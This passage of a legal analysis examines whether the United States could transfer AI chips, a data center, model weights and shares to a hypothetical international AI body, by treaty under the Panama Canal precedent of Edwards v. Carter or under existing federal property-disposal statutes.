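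Exempting peace treaties from the two-thirds vote worried delegates who feared losing territory in a peace settlement. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts warned that "the dearest interests will be at stake, as the fisheries, territory". One proposal would have restored the two-thirds vote for peace treaties that gave up territory. Roger Sherman of Connecticut wanted to go further and forbid giving up territory in such treaties "without the sanction of the Legislature", which would have included the House. On September 8 the delegates instead voted eight states to three to remove the exemption, so that every treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate. Bell added that the Convention had also rejected a proposal to require both houses' approval for all treaties.

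The majority concluded that the Framers chose a large Senate majority, rather than a House vote, as the safeguard against bad cessions. It found support in the state ratifying conventions. Virginia's convention proposed an amendment requiring three-fourths of both houses to approve a treaty giving up territorial rights, and North Carolina's convention proposed something similar, but neither proposal became part of the Constitution.

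MacKinnon suggested that the delegates may instead have rejected these proposals because the Property Clause already protected the House's role. He thought they would have feared leaving such decisions to a nearly empty Senate. With 13 states and 26 senators, a bare quorum was 14, so ten senators from as few as five states could have approved a treaty.

The timing makes this explanation less convincing. The Property Clause was already in the draft when Sherman made his proposal, and he would have had little reason to ask for the legislature's consent if he thought the draft already required it. MacKinnon's account focuses on the proposal for a two-thirds Senate vote and does not address Sherman's.

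In the Virginia debates, Governor Edmund Randolph argued that this section of Article IV protected the Union against dismemberment. William Grayson answered that the clause "could not be construed to be a limitation on the power of making treaties". The majority relied on Grayson, but he opposed the Constitution and so had a reason to make the treaty power sound dangerous.

MacKinnon also observed that the delegates had discussed land, fishing and navigation, but never buildings or equipment. The majority's argument about territory is stronger than his. On movable property, the Convention's records show only that nobody raised the question.

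### What the Supreme Court had said

Both sides quoted Supreme Court opinions, and the D.C. Circuit's two opinions show how little those cases had in common with the canal:

| Case | Statement about the power | What the case was about |
|---|---|---|
| *Holden v. Joy* (1872) | A treaty can give good title to federal land without an act of Congress | Land that the Cherokee had received by treaty |
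| *Jones v. Meehan* (1899) | A treaty with a tribe can give individuals good title to tribal land | A lease of land set aside for a Chippewa chief |
| *Francis v. Francis* (1906) | Full ownership can pass by treaty alone | Michigan land reserved in an Indian treaty |
| *Wisconsin Central Railroad v. Price County* (1890) | Congress's power excludes any authority that could interfere with it | State taxes on federal land |
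| *United States v. Celestine* (1909) | The power belongs to Congress "and to it alone" | Federal jurisdiction over a crime on a reservation |
| *Sioux Tribe v. United States* (1942) | The power belongs "exclusively" to Congress | Land that the President set aside by executive order |

None of these cases decided whether a treaty can give federal property to a foreign country, so their statements on that point are dicta, remarks the court did not need to make to reach its decision. The majority read *Wisconsin Central* and *Celestine* as cases about federal power against the states, and *Sioux Tribe* as a case about a President acting without the Senate. Those distinctions are sound, though the words "to it alone" are hard to explain away entirely.

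MacKinnon objected that the Indian treaties were a special kind of agreement, which Congress ended by statute in 1871. He also argued that the United States had not given the Chippewa chief anything, because the tribe had kept this piece of land when it ceded the rest, and the chief's title came from his people. The majority answered that American law gave tribes only a right to occupy their land and gave the underlying title to the United States, so a treaty that made an individual the full owner transferred a federal interest. In *Jones*, the Supreme Court had considered and rejected the older view that MacKinnon preferred.

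*Holden* is closer to an ordinary gift of federal land, because the Cherokee received land west of the Mississippi that they had not owned before. But Congress had authorized such exchanges in 1830 and later appropriated about $4.5 million to carry out the treaty. The Court said it did not need to decide whether the treaty alone would have been enough. Bell acknowledged that the Indian cases were not "a sufficient answer" on their own. Still, they show that the Supreme Court repeatedly saw nothing strange in a treaty that passed title to land.

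### What past treaties had done

Hansell told the House committee that the treaty precedents "look two ways". The main examples are:

| Agreement | What the United States gave up | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1819 | Claims beyond the Sabine River, in return for Florida | Passed laws to take over Florida, but none to authorize the cession |
| Britain, 1842 | Claims along the northeastern border | Appropriated money for Maine and Massachusetts |
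| Britain, 1846 | Claims in the Northwest above the 49th parallel | Organized the remaining territory |
| Panama, 1942 | Water and sewer systems, and surplus railroad land | Authorized the transfer in 1943 |
| Panama, 1955 | A railroad yard and other land; separately, a pier and small boundary areas | Authorized the first group in 1957 |
| Honduras, 1971 | Land, buildings and equipment on the Swan Islands | Passed no specific law |
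| Japan, 1971 | Property on Okinawa and nearby islands | Passed no specific law, though a general statute may have applied |

MacKinnon regarded the three nineteenth-century treaties as settlements of disputed claims. A country that gives up a disputed claim has arguably admitted that it never owned the land. He quoted the constitutional scholar Westel Willoughby, who wrote in 1929 that the United States had never given another country territory that indisputably belonged to it.

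The 1819 treaty does not fit this description perfectly. President Monroe told Congress that the American claim beyond the Sabine "was believed to be well founded", and Bell noted that many members thought the treaty gave away American land. Henry Clay raised the objection as early as 1820, in a House resolution stating that no treaty could give up territory without Congress's agreement, but the House never voted on it.

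The Panama precedents support the House most strongly. The 1942 agreement promised a transfer only after Congress had approved it. Tom Connally of Texas, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate that "Congress alone can vest title" to federal property in someone else. Other senators wanted a treaty instead. The Senate passed the resolution by 40 votes to 29, six votes short of the two-thirds a treaty would have needed. On those numbers, only the route that Connally's view of the Constitution supported could have passed. He may still have been right, but the episode is weaker evidence of a settled understanding because his view also suited the vote count.

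The 1955 treaty used both methods. Article V made the transfer of a railroad yard and other land depend on legislation. Article VII handed over a pier at once, and the Library of Congress study found no sign that anyone had asked Congress to authorize it. MacKinnon argued that the 1957 statute retroactively approved the smaller transfers by authorizing money for replacements. But the statute describes that property as conveyed "by operation of articles VI or VII of the treaty", which suggests that Congress thought the treaty had already transferred it.

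The two 1971 treaties matter more for computer equipment because they covered movable property as well as land. Hansell said the transfers had apparently relied on either the treaties or general statutes for surplus property abroad. MacKinnon attributed the Okinawa transfer to the statutes. He dismissed the Swan Islands gift as too small to justify legislation, but the Property Clause has no exception for small gifts. If Panama could not receive a railroad without a House vote, Honduras should not have received buildings and equipment without one. MacKinnon was more consistent about the 1955 boundary changes, which he suggested might also have been unconstitutional.

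Presidents have sometimes transferred federal property by treaty alone, and Congress has tolerated it, but no earlier gift by treaty came close to the canal's value.

### A gift compared with an appropriation

MacKinnon's best argument, which does not depend on old treaties or drafting records, compares disposing of property to spending money. He thought it unreasonable that Carter could give Panama a canal worth $8 billion without a House vote, when paying Panama that sum would have required one. He called a disposal of federal property "to all intents and purposes an appropriation". He also cited House rules, first adopted in 1794 and amended later, that put bills appropriating "money, or property" through the same procedure.

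If a treaty promised the international body $400 million to buy the 10,000 chips in the hypothetical package, Congress would have to appropriate the money. If an agency had already spent $400 million on the chips, the majority's rule would let a treaty transfer them without a House vote. Taxpayers would pay the same amount either way, and the body would end up with the same chips. An administration that expected to lose a House vote could therefore buy equipment for an agency first and transfer it by treaty later.

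The majority answered that the Constitution's language treats money and property differently. One can add that the House has some part in such a gift, because Congress votes on an agency's money before the agency buys anything and again if it needs replacements. Treaties have also cost the government money without anyone treating them as appropriations, as when the treaty in *Peggy* deprived the United States of half the proceeds of the ship. A treaty also needs two-thirds of the Senate, so a minority of senators can block a gift that would pass as an ordinary bill.

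These answers are only partly satisfying. Voting to equip a federal laboratory is different from voting to equip an international body, and half a captured schooner is weak precedent for a gift worth billions. MacKinnon identified a real gap in the House's control of public wealth, but to close it a court would have to extend a rule about drawing money from the Treasury to property that is not drawn from it. A judge guided mainly by the text would probably side with the majority, while one who looked to the purpose of the spending rule could reasonably side with MacKinnon.

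### Where the scholars stood

The majority quoted the American Law Institute's 1965 *Restatement*, an influential summary of foreign relations law. The *Restatement* explains that Congress's power over a subject does not by itself prevent a self-executing treaty on that subject. Its example is foreign commerce, however, and MacKinnon was right that the passage does not settle whether such a treaty can dispose of property.

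The majority counted the individual scholars Louis Henkin, Louis Pollak, Covey Oliver and John Norton Moore as supporters. It named Raoul Berger as an opponent and understood him to argue that a treaty could not do anything the Constitution gives Congress the power to do. MacKinnon disavowed that broader theory, which would also rule out most self-executing commercial treaties.

The majority and MacKinnon both claimed support from a 1972 book in which Henkin wrote that the President cannot "dispose of American territory or property", even for foreign affairs purposes. MacKinnon read this to include treaties. The majority read it to mean the President acting alone, which fits the passage better because the sentence just before it concerns what the President cannot do "unilaterally", and the passage ends with a limit on executive orders. MacKinnon's more defensible point was that Henkin had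 not directly addressed whether a treaty could transfer property without legislation.

In June 1977 the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, wrote to the House committee's chairman that the United States could give up its interest in the Canal Zone "only through an act of Congress". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee took the opposite view and approved the treaties 14 to 1. Even the senator who voted no did not dispute the power to transfer property by treaty. The dispute also prompted law review articles, including Merin's *The Treaty Power and Congressional Power in Conflict* (1977) and Powe's *The Panama Canal Treaty and the Constitution* (1978).

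### How much authority the ruling has now

*Edwards* is precedent in the D.C. Circuit, but other federal appeals courts do not have to follow it. Plaintiffs often sue federal officials in the federal trial court in Washington, and appeals from that court go to the D.C. Circuit.

The majority's decision is also weaker because the court never established its jurisdiction. Carter's lawyers had argued that the House members lacked standing, that they had sued too early, and that the case raised a political question. The majority left all three undecided because it thought the merits were "so clearly against the parties asserting jurisdiction". In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected this practice and held that a federal court must generally establish its jurisdiction before it rules on the merits. *Steel Co.* did not concern the canal or property,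 but a lawyer attacking *Edwards* could now argue that the court had no authority to announce the rule. A court outside Washington might still follow the majority's reasoning if persuaded by it, but would have less reason to defer to the ruling itself.

The majority also assumed, without deciding, that the canal property belonged to the United States. Neither side had asked it to decide that question.

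The Supreme Court has since been cautious about giving treaties domestic effect. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that a treaty commitment to comply with judgments of the International Court of Justice did not by itself bind American courts, and that the President, acting alone, could not make it binding. The decision still allows for self-executing treaties, but it makes careful wording more important. A treaty under which the United States "hereby transfers" its chips is much more likely to pass title than one under which it "agrees to transfer" them. The canal treaty used the direct form, "transfers, without charge".

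In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court interpreted a chemical weapons statute narrowly, and three justices wrote separately about limits on the treaty power or on Congress's power to carry out treaties. They worried mainly that treaties might expand federal power into local matters. A gift of federal property to an international body is plainly an international matter and takes nothing from the states, so *Bond* threatens *Edwards* less than *Steel Co.* does.

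### Applying the rule to the AI assets

The majority's reasoning does not require the recipient to be a country. In *Jones*, the Chippewa chief received land as an individual under a treaty between his people and the United States. By analogy, a treaty that creates an international body could also give it property.

The 1967 draft canal treaties come even closer to the invented package. They would have created a Joint Administration with its own legal personality to take over the canal company's assets and liabilities. According to the Library of Congress study, the property terms were a proper subject for a treaty, but the study left open whether they needed legislation to take effect. The United States would have appointed five of the Joint Administration's nine board members, but other countries could outvote it in the invented body. That difference makes a House vote more desirable, but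 it does not obviously change who has the legal power to make the gift.

A court might hesitate to apply *Edwards* to a data center in Tennessee. The canal in that case was abroad, and the main examples of treaties that gave away land well inside the United States are the Indian treaties, which the court might consider special. The Supreme Court said in *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890) that a treaty cannot cede part of a state's territory without the state's consent, but transferring ownership of the land to the international body would leave it part of Tennessee.

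Congress drew the same distinction in 1932. It authorized a change in the Canal Zone's boundary so that the United States could build a legation on Panamanian territory, but the law expressly kept American title to the land.

The Property Clause does not distinguish between land and other property, so the majority's textual argument applies to both the chips and the shares. The 1971 treaties with Honduras and Japan give some support for transferring movable equipment by treaty. The drafting history gives very little, because the delegates were worried about losing territory. Shares resemble the property in the old treaties even less than chips do, but a self-executing treaty could probably transfer them if the government lawfully owned them.

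**The laboratory's weights.** The Property Clause applies to sending a copy of the weights only if doing so disposes of property, and even then a treaty could authorize it under *Edwards*. Lawyers who wanted to avoid that unsettled question could therefore have the treaty authorize the transfer. The treaty should specify which copies and legal rights the body would receive, because a general promise to share a model might not be self-executing.

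A 1959 treaty returned property that the United States had seized from Austrian owners during the Second World War, and no act of Congress was needed to carry it out. According to *Disposal by Treaty of United States Property Rights in Panama*, the State Department maintained that the property did not "belong to the United States" in the constitutional sense, and that a treaty would have been enough even if it did. The treaty is a stronger precedent for returning seized AI model weights to their developer than for giving them to someone else.

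In a 1963 treaty with Mexico, the United States agreed to transfer land near El Paso, some of which was privately owned. Congress had to authorize the purchase of the private land before the transfer. If the developer still owned the weights, the government would likewise have to acquire them and pay compensation, which would require an appropriation.

Any promise to support the body after the transfer would also need an act of Congress. If the treaty committed the United States to replace a fifth of the 10,000 chips each year, the 2,000 replacements would cost $80 million a year at $40,000 each. No official could pay for them until Congress appropriated the money.

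The House first asserted its independence on this point in 1796, when carrying out the Jay Treaty with Britain required money. Chief Justice Oliver Ellsworth thought the House was obliged to provide it. The House voted the money but also adopted a resolution claiming the right to decide for itself whether to carry out such treaties. The House's discretion over appropriations is now generally accepted. But if it refused to fund the AI body's running costs, the body would still own the chips and building already transferred.

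## Existing statutes that could carry AI assets to an international body

Congress has already passed many laws that let officials sell, lend or give away federal property. If one of these laws fits, an administration might be able to contribute AI assets without a treaty or a new act. For each law, a government lawyer would check which assets it covers, whether an international body may receive them, what the body must pay, and whether Congress has set a cap or requires notice.

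| Law | Assets covered | Can an international body receive them? | Price | Cap or notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title 40, donation | Surplus movable property | No | Free, apart from handling | No cap |
| Title 40, sale | Surplus property, including land | Yes | Usually market value | Advance statement to Congress for most negotiated sales |
| Title 40, foreign excess property | Excess property abroad | Yes | Cash, credit or other property | None |
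| Foreign Assistance Act, section 607 | Services and commodities | Yes | Full reimbursement | $1 million a year on long credit |
| Foreign Assistance Act, section 608 | Mainly excess movable property | Yes, through an aid program | Can be free | $45 million a year before American donees get priority |
| Excess defense articles | Excess military stocks | No, only countries | Can be free | $500 million a year; 30 days' notice |
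| Emergency drawdown | Military stocks | Yes, as military assistance | Free | Generally $100 million a year; prior notice |
| Arms Export Control Act | Defense articles | Yes, if eligible | Sale price or rent | Notice of large sales and long leases |
| UN Participation Act | Loans of equipment | Only the United Nations | Normally reimbursed | Needs a UN request |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 161(j) | Energy Department property | Not excluded | None set | None |
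| Research equipment law | Excess research equipment | Possibly | Free | None |
| Cooperative research agreements | Use of laboratory staff, equipment and inventions | Probably | With or without payment | No cap |
| Federal patent licensing | Federally owned inventions | Yes | Royalties or none | Public notice of exclusive licenses |
| International Center Act | One site in Washington | Yes | Set by the Secretary of State | Limited to the site |

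Most laws that allow a gift cover only property the government no longer needs, but an international body would want AI assets that are still useful.

### How Title 40 sorts unwanted property

Title 40 of the U.S. Code, which restates a 1949 statute, is the general law on unwanted federal property. Property becomes *excess* when the head of the agency that controls it determines that the agency does not need it. Other federal agencies can then take it. If the head of the General Services Administration (GSA) determines that no federal agency needs it, the property becomes *surplus*, and GSA can donate or sell it.

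An international body cannot receive a donation of surplus chips. GSA donates surplus property through state agencies, and under Title 40 each agency can distribute it only within its own state. The recipients must be public bodies such as cities and tribes, tax-exempt organizations for education or public health, or veterans' groups. The international body could set up a tax-exempt research institute in Maryland, for example, to apply for the chips. But the state agency would have to restrict the use of any item that originally cost $5,000 or more, such as a $40,000 chip. It would also have to take the chips back if the institute did not put them to the agreed use within a year.

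GSA may also donate property to a "public body", but only if the property has no commercial value or would cost more to keep than it would sell for. Working AI chips would not qualify. Title 40 also generally prohibits an agency from avoiding these rules by awarding the international body a grant and then obtaining excess chips for it. One exception covers public agencies and tax-exempt nonprofits with federal grants, but the sponsoring agency must pay the Treasury a quarter of the original price. For 10,000 chips bought at $40,000 each, that would be $100 million.

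A sale is more realistic, since Title 40 does not restrict who may buy surplus property. GSA must normally advertise for bids, and a technology company might outbid the international body. But GSA can negotiate a sale of movable property if the sale would promote national security. It must still seek whatever competition is feasible and, if the property is worth more than $15,000, send Congress an explanation before the sale.

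The statute does not expressly require fair market value for a negotiated sale on national security grounds, though it does for several other kinds of negotiated sale. A lawyer could therefore argue that GSA may accept a lower price. A one-dollar price would be hard to defend, because Congress wrote separate rules for donations and limited who could receive them.

Paying would also give the international body more secure ownership. Under Title 40, a bill of sale for surplus property is conclusive evidence that the agency followed the disposal rules, but only if the recipient paid value and did not know of any violation. A gift would lack this protection, which matters because of *Royal Indemnity*. The law allows sales for "other property", so the body could pay partly in kind, perhaps with a license for the United States to use the models it trains on the chips.

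Title 40 defines property as "any interest in property", with a few exceptions, so it also covers the 10 percent shareholding in the hypothetical package. An agency could more honestly call shares excess than it could working chips, because it seldom needs shares to do its job. The international body would still have to buy the shares, and the law under which the agency acquired them might impose other conditions.

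### Whether weights and data are records

Title 40's definition of property excludes "records of the Government". If a model's weights are records, GSA cannot dispose of them as surplus property.

Title 40 does not define records, so the natural place to look for a definition is the Federal Records Act, which governs how agencies keep their files. Under that act, records include information in any form that an agency makes or receives in public business and keeps as evidence of its activities or because the data are informative. Much of a laboratory's training data would meet this definition, as would its logs of how it trained the model.

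The weights are harder to classify, but they look more like a tool than a record. They are recorded information, and the laboratory keeps them because of what the numbers encode. But it keeps them mainly to run the model, as it does a simulation program, and nobody consults the individual numbers to learn what the agency did. This argument is weaker for an old version that the laboratory keeps only to document its research.

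The consequences depend on whether the United States keeps the original. The Federal Records Act bars agencies from giving away or destroying records except under the Act's procedures, but agencies routinely give out copies. So if the weights are records, the laboratory could not use Title 40 to give away its only set, though it might send the body a copy under some other authority. The records exclusion would matter most if the United States wanted to prove that it had completely given up a dangerous model.

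Congress has also passed a special rule for donating surplus computers through nonprofit refurbishers. The rule, in Title 40, defines technology equipment as a "physical asset", which would include a drive but not the files stored on it.

### Hardware that is already abroad

Title 40 has looser rules for *foreign excess property*, which is excess property outside the United States and the places the statute treats as domestic, such as Puerto Rico, Guam and Palau. The head of the agency that holds the property is responsible for disposing of it in line with American foreign policy. The agency does not have to offer the property to state agencies first, and these rules set no annual cap and do not require it to notify Congress.

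The agency can sell, exchange, lease or transfer the property for cash, credit or other property, on terms it considers proper. But Title 40 allows a donation only if the property has no commercial value or would cost more to keep than a sale would bring in. Moving the chips to Geneva would therefore let the agency choose the buyer without public bidding, but not give working chips away.

The definition of foreign excess property depends on where the property is, not how it got there, so it does not forbid an agency from shipping chips abroad in order to use these rules. If an American facility near Geneva used the chips for two years and then replaced them, they would be ordinary foreign excess property. But if the agency declared them excess as soon as they arrived, it would have to explain what had changed since they were shipped. If it did not need the chips when they left Tennessee,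 they were already domestic excess, and other agencies should have had a chance to take them. A court might then treat the shipment as an evasion of the domestic rules.

Title 40 also lets an agency exchange foreign excess property for "substantial benefits" or for the discharge of claims under a lawful settlement. On the more natural reading, the benefit must come from settling a claim, and the United States would have no claim against a new body. An administration could still argue that access to the international body's safety research is a substantial benefit, but the agency would do better to trade the chips for a license, which is easier to defend as "other property".

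### Foreign assistance law

The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 is more useful because it names international organizations as recipients. Under section 607, codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, any federal agency may supply them with services and commodities if the President determines that this would further the purposes of the aid program. The organization must pay in advance or reimburse the agency, normally within 180 days after the end of the fiscal year. The act also allows credit for up to three years with interest, but only $1 million a year is available for such arrangements, which would buy 25 chips.

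Section 607 would suit a contribution of computing services better than a gift of hardware. A national laboratory could run the international body's programs, or let the body query a federal model, and charge for the service. The laboratory would keep its machines and model weights and would not have to declare any property excess.

Section 608 covers excess property and, in a few cases, property that an agency still uses. Another part of the act lets the President make voluntary contributions to international organizations on a grant basis. Together, these provisions let the aid program acquire property and supply it to an organization for free, using aid funds to cover the costs. Before shipping excess property under section 607 or 608, the aid agency must also meet the conditions in section 2357 of the U.S. Code, including a written finding that the recipient needs the property and can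 use it.

Two dollar limits in section 608 restrict gifts of domestic excess property, and both use the original purchase price:

- The aid program may hold no more than $15 million of it at any one time in advance of known needs. That is 375 of the chips.
- It may transfer up to $45 million of it a year without first checking whether American donees need it. That is 1,125 chips, so all 10,000 would take nine years.

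The program can exceed the $45 million figure if the property isn't needed for GSA's donation system, but American universities would probably want AI chips.

Section 608 also encourages the aid program to use "other property already owned by an agency" if this would save a substantial amount. That phrase does not require the property to be excess. But the special account for acquiring property in advance holds only $5 million, enough for 125 chips if the agency charged what it had paid for them.

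All of this must further the purposes of the aid program, which are broad and, for some provisions, include economic support, peacekeeping and antiterrorism assistance. A body that gave poorer countries access to medical or agricultural models would easily fit these purposes. If the body existed mainly to control dangerous AI research, the President would have to explain how it served one of them.

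The Foreign Assistance Act also covers private information that the government holds under restrictions, which could include a company's model weights. If an official violates those restrictions by disclosing the information while providing foreign assistance, the owner's only remedy is to seek compensation from the United States. Suppose an agency gave the international body a commercial model that it had licensed only for its own use. If the law protected the weights as a trade secret, the developer could seek payment but probably could not use the act to get them back. The provision limits the owner's remedies but does not authorize the agency to break its license.

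### Military stocks

The best-known power to give away American military equipment is the excess defense articles program in Title 22, which lets the President transfer excess articles to other countries for free. The articles must come from existing Defense Department stocks or from the Coast Guard, so Energy Department chips would not qualify.

The recipients of excess defense articles must be "countries", and an international body is not a country. A since-repealed accounting rule for these articles referred to a "foreign country or international organization", according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes, so Congress knew how to include organizations when it wanted to. The President might instead give the chips to the body's host country, which could pass them on. However, the President must justify the choice of recipient country to Congress. For a transfer of this size, the President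 must also explain its purpose, and an honest explanation would reveal that the country was only an intermediary.

Other conditions would be hard to meet. The transfer must not harm military readiness, and the Defense Department may not spend its procurement money in connection with it. The President must also determine that the gift would not reduce American companies' opportunities to sell equipment to the recipient. A free supply of 10,000 chips could easily replace a sale by an American chipmaker.

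The President can also order a *drawdown*, which takes equipment directly from military stocks even if it is not excess. The main drawdown power applies when an unforeseen emergency requires immediate military assistance to a country or an international organization and no other law can meet the need. It is generally limited to $100 million a year, and the President must notify Congress first. Congress has separately authorized up to $1 billion a year for Taiwan. A planned contribution to a research body would not be a response to an unforeseen emergency, and would be hard to call military assistance.

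The Arms Export Control Act, the main law on government arms sales, allows transfers to international organizations. The President must first find that supplying the organization will strengthen American security and promote world peace. The organization must also agree not to transfer the equipment to anyone else without the President's consent. The other members of the hypothetical body could outvote the United States on such transfers, so the body's charter would have to give the United States a veto over them.

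The price of a sale under this act would be based on replacement cost or actual value, depending on whether the government planned to replace the chips. A lease may be more attractive. The government can lease defense articles for up to five years if they are "not for the time" needed for public use. This test is easier to meet than showing that the articles are excess, because the government may need them again later. It must keep the right to recall them. The rent normally covers depreciation, which would be $80 million a year if the $400 million of chips lost all their value in five years. But the act waives that requirement for leases for cooperative research or development. A joint AI research project could therefore get Defense Department chips without paying rent if the chips counted as defense articles and the department could spare them.

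The UN Participation Act of 1945 is narrower. It lets the President lend equipment to the United Nations, at the UN's request, for activities aimed at settling disputes peacefully, normally in return for reimbursement. A new body outside the United Nations could not borrow under this law, and a UN agency for AI would have to show that its computing served that purpose.

### Energy Department property

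The Atomic Energy Act gives the Energy Department the broadest power of any existing law discussed here. Congress originally gave this power to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories the department inherited.

Section 161(g) lets the department "sell, lease, grant, and dispose of" property only as the act provides, so the department must find authority for a particular transfer elsewhere in the act. Section 161(j) may supply that authority. It lets the department dispose of radioactive materials as it thinks desirable, and do the same with any other property if it considers a special disposition to be in the interest of national security. The department can act without regard to nearly all of Title 40 of the U.S. Code, or any other law.

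Section 161(j) does not require a finding that the property is excess, and it sets no price, cap or list of eligible recipients. If the Energy Secretary concluded that an international body would make dangerous AI research safer for the United States, the department could argue that section 161(j) lets it give chips, a building or a copy of a laboratory's model weights to that body.

The argument has weaknesses. Section 161 grants powers only for "the performance of its functions", and the Commission's functions concerned atomic energy. A model that a weapons laboratory trained to simulate nuclear explosions falls within those functions, but a general scientific model from the Genesis Mission may not. The provision's U.S. Code heading, "Disposition of surplus materials", suggests a narrower purpose, though the operative text does not limit the power to surplus. A court might also read "any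 other property" in light of the radioactive materials that come just before it. It might doubt, too, that Congress meant to authorize a $400 million gift to a foreign-controlled body in so few words.

A separate law lets the department sell or lease buildings and related equipment at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State to soften the economic effect of cutbacks. Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the department to receive estimated fair market or rental value. Congress probably needed this law because helping a local economy is not a national security purpose. If so, the law can coexist with section 161(j), although a critic could argue that Congress would not have needed it if the department could already give such property away. Section 161(j) is still the best existing authority for a gift of assets that are in use, but a cautious international body would want more than a disputed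 reading of one clause before relying on the chips.

A separate power lets the department lease out land and related equipment at sites it is closing or reconfiguring, but only if it does not need the property. These leases normally last up to ten years, and the rent can be below market value. The international body could use such a lease to turn an unused laboratory building into its data center.

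### Research equipment, joint research and patents

Under 15 U.S.C. 3710(i), a federal laboratory can give excess research equipment to an educational institution or nonprofit organization for technical and scientific education or research. Title passes with the gift. The law does not expressly limit these gifts to American organizations, so an international body modeled on CERN could argue that it qualifies as a nonprofit. Under a 1996 executive order, reproduced in Title 40, agencies must give schools and nonprofits the highest preference when donating educationally useful equipment. The order's stated aim is to put computers in American classrooms, so it does not help an international body's case.

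This law would suit the chips better than any other that allows gifts of excess property. It has no dollar cap and requires no notice to Congress, and the laboratory does not have to wait for GSA to find the chips surplus. It covers model weights less well, because "research equipment" ordinarily means instruments and machines.

Cooperative research agreements avoid the excess test. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property to joint research, with or without payment, though it cannot give its partner money. Permitted partners include "other persons", which could cover an international body. Laboratories must give preference to businesses in the United States that agree to manufacture there. A cooperative agreement could give the body's scientists years of access to a federal model. It is a doubtful basis for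 transferring equipment permanently, since the statute covers contributions to a joint project.

The main statutes for inventions, 35 U.S.C. 207 to 209, let agencies grant exclusive or non-exclusive licenses of federally owned inventions, with or without royalties. This settles for most purposes the dispute in *Public Citizen v. Sampson*. The applicant must supply a plan to develop or market the invention, and the agency must give public notice before it grants an exclusive license. An agency also normally licenses the use or sale of an invention in the United States only to someone who agrees to manufacture the resulting products substantially in the United States. That preference would be awkward for a body that wanted to build chips in several member countries and use them in an American data center, but the agency can depart from it because the rule applies only "normally".

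### Land for international organizations

The International Center Act of 1968 expressly authorized the Secretary of State to sell, exchange or lease a federal site in northwest Washington, formerly part of the National Bureau of Standards, to foreign governments and international organizations. INTELSAT, then an international organization that ran communications satellites, built its headquarters there.

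The act shows that Congress has been willing to authorize the placement of international organizations on federal land under a standing power, without voting on each recipient. But it covers only that site, and organizations must use the land for offices and similar facilities, so it cannot be used to transfer a data center in Tennessee.

For the data center, GSA would have to rely mainly on Title 40. GSA's power to negotiate a sale on national security grounds covers only movable property. To sell land without public bidding, it would normally have to show that the land's condition or unusual circumstances made bidding impractical, and that a negotiated sale would bring fair market value. The body could therefore buy the building and land once they were surplus, but could not get them for free.

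### Whether working chips can be excess

If the 10,000 chips are two years old and run day and night, an agency head could not honestly find that the agency does not need them.

The chips might become excess in two ways. First, the agency could replace them with newer ones. The old chips would still not be surplus if another agency wanted them, and one probably would, because computing power is in demand. Second, the government could end the work that the chips supported. Title 40 defines excess by the agency's "needs or responsibilities", which depend on its mission. If the United States agreed to stop training certain models and leave that work to the international body, the agency might no longer need the chips. This would be the most credible route, because the finding that the chips were unneeded would reflect a change in policy. But if the agency asked Congress the next year for money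 to buy 10,000 similar chips, the request would be good evidence that the finding was false.

The dollar limits matter less than the excess test, and their effect depends on how each law measures value. If the chips now sell for half their original price, or $20,000 each, the limits work out as follows:

| Yearly limit | Measure of value | Chips allowed at $40,000 each | Chips allowed at $20,000 each |
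|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million for excess defense articles | Probably current value | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| $100 million for emergency drawdowns | Purchase price, adjusted for condition and market value | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| $45 million under section 608 | Original purchase price | 1,125 | 1,125, because depreciation does not count |

Congress last raised the yearly limit on transfers of excess defense articles in 2014, from $425 million to $500 million. The limit applies to the "aggregate value" of the year's transfers, but that section of Title 22 doesn't specify how to measure value for this purpose. The same section uses original cost for the $7 million threshold that triggers notice to Congress, which suggests that the yearly limit uses a different measure. The Foreign Assistance Act's general definition supports using current value, since it defines an excess article's value as its actual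 value plus what the government spends on repairing it. All 10,000 chips would fit under the limit on either measure. They would count for $200 million at current value, or $400 million at the purchase price, which would leave $100 million for all other recipients that year. The President would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice, because the chips originally cost far more than $7 million.

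If the laboratory keeps the original weights, it has no need for a second copy, so it could call a copy excess as soon as it made one. That would satisfy the wording of the excess test, but the laboratory may need to remain the only holder of the model, and giving the copy away would end that exclusivity.

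## What a new act of Congress could authorize, and its limits

Most existing statutes let officials give away only property that the government no longer needs. An administration that wanted to contribute working chips, or a model still in use, would therefore do best to ask Congress for a new law. Congress could name the international body, list the assets and authorize an official to transfer them for free. The Constitution puts few limits on such a gift, but it restricts how Congress can keep control of the assets afterwards.

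### The "without limitation" cases

Lawyers who defend a broad disposal power usually start with *Gratiot*, the 1840 case about the smelters' lease. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote there that Congress's power over federal property is "without limitation", though the dispute concerned only one contract.

In *Alabama v. Texas* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the phrase to an actual gift. The Court had earlier ruled that the United States, rather than the states, had paramount rights in the seabed off California, Louisiana and Texas. In the Submerged Lands Act of 1953, Congress gave coastal states the seabed within their boundaries, including its oil. Some states received a strip three miles wide and others about ten miles, while most received nothing. Alabama and Rhode Island asked the Court for permission to sue, arguing that the United States held these rights in trust for all the states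 and could not give away part of its sovereignty.

The Court denied permission to file the complaints in a short opinion made up almost entirely of quotations, the first from *Gratiot*. In *United States v. Louisiana* (1960), it treated that denial as a decision on the merits, describing *Alabama v. Texas* as having upheld the act under the power to dispose of federal property.

Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas dissented. Both accepted that Congress may part with ordinary federal property, but they thought the ocean was different. Black doubted that Congress could sell the Atlantic. Douglas called the coastal sea a protective belt for the whole nation and said the federal government could not give up its authority over it.

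An opponent of an AI transfer could argue that a powerful model is more than ordinary property because it also protects the nation. But the United States could still train another model and regulate AI at home. Justice Stanley Reed made a similar point in 1954, noting that the Submerged Lands Act preserved federal authority over navigation, defense and international affairs. The objection would be stronger if the United States destroyed its own copies and promised never to build a comparable system, though even then a later Congress could override the promise in domestic law.

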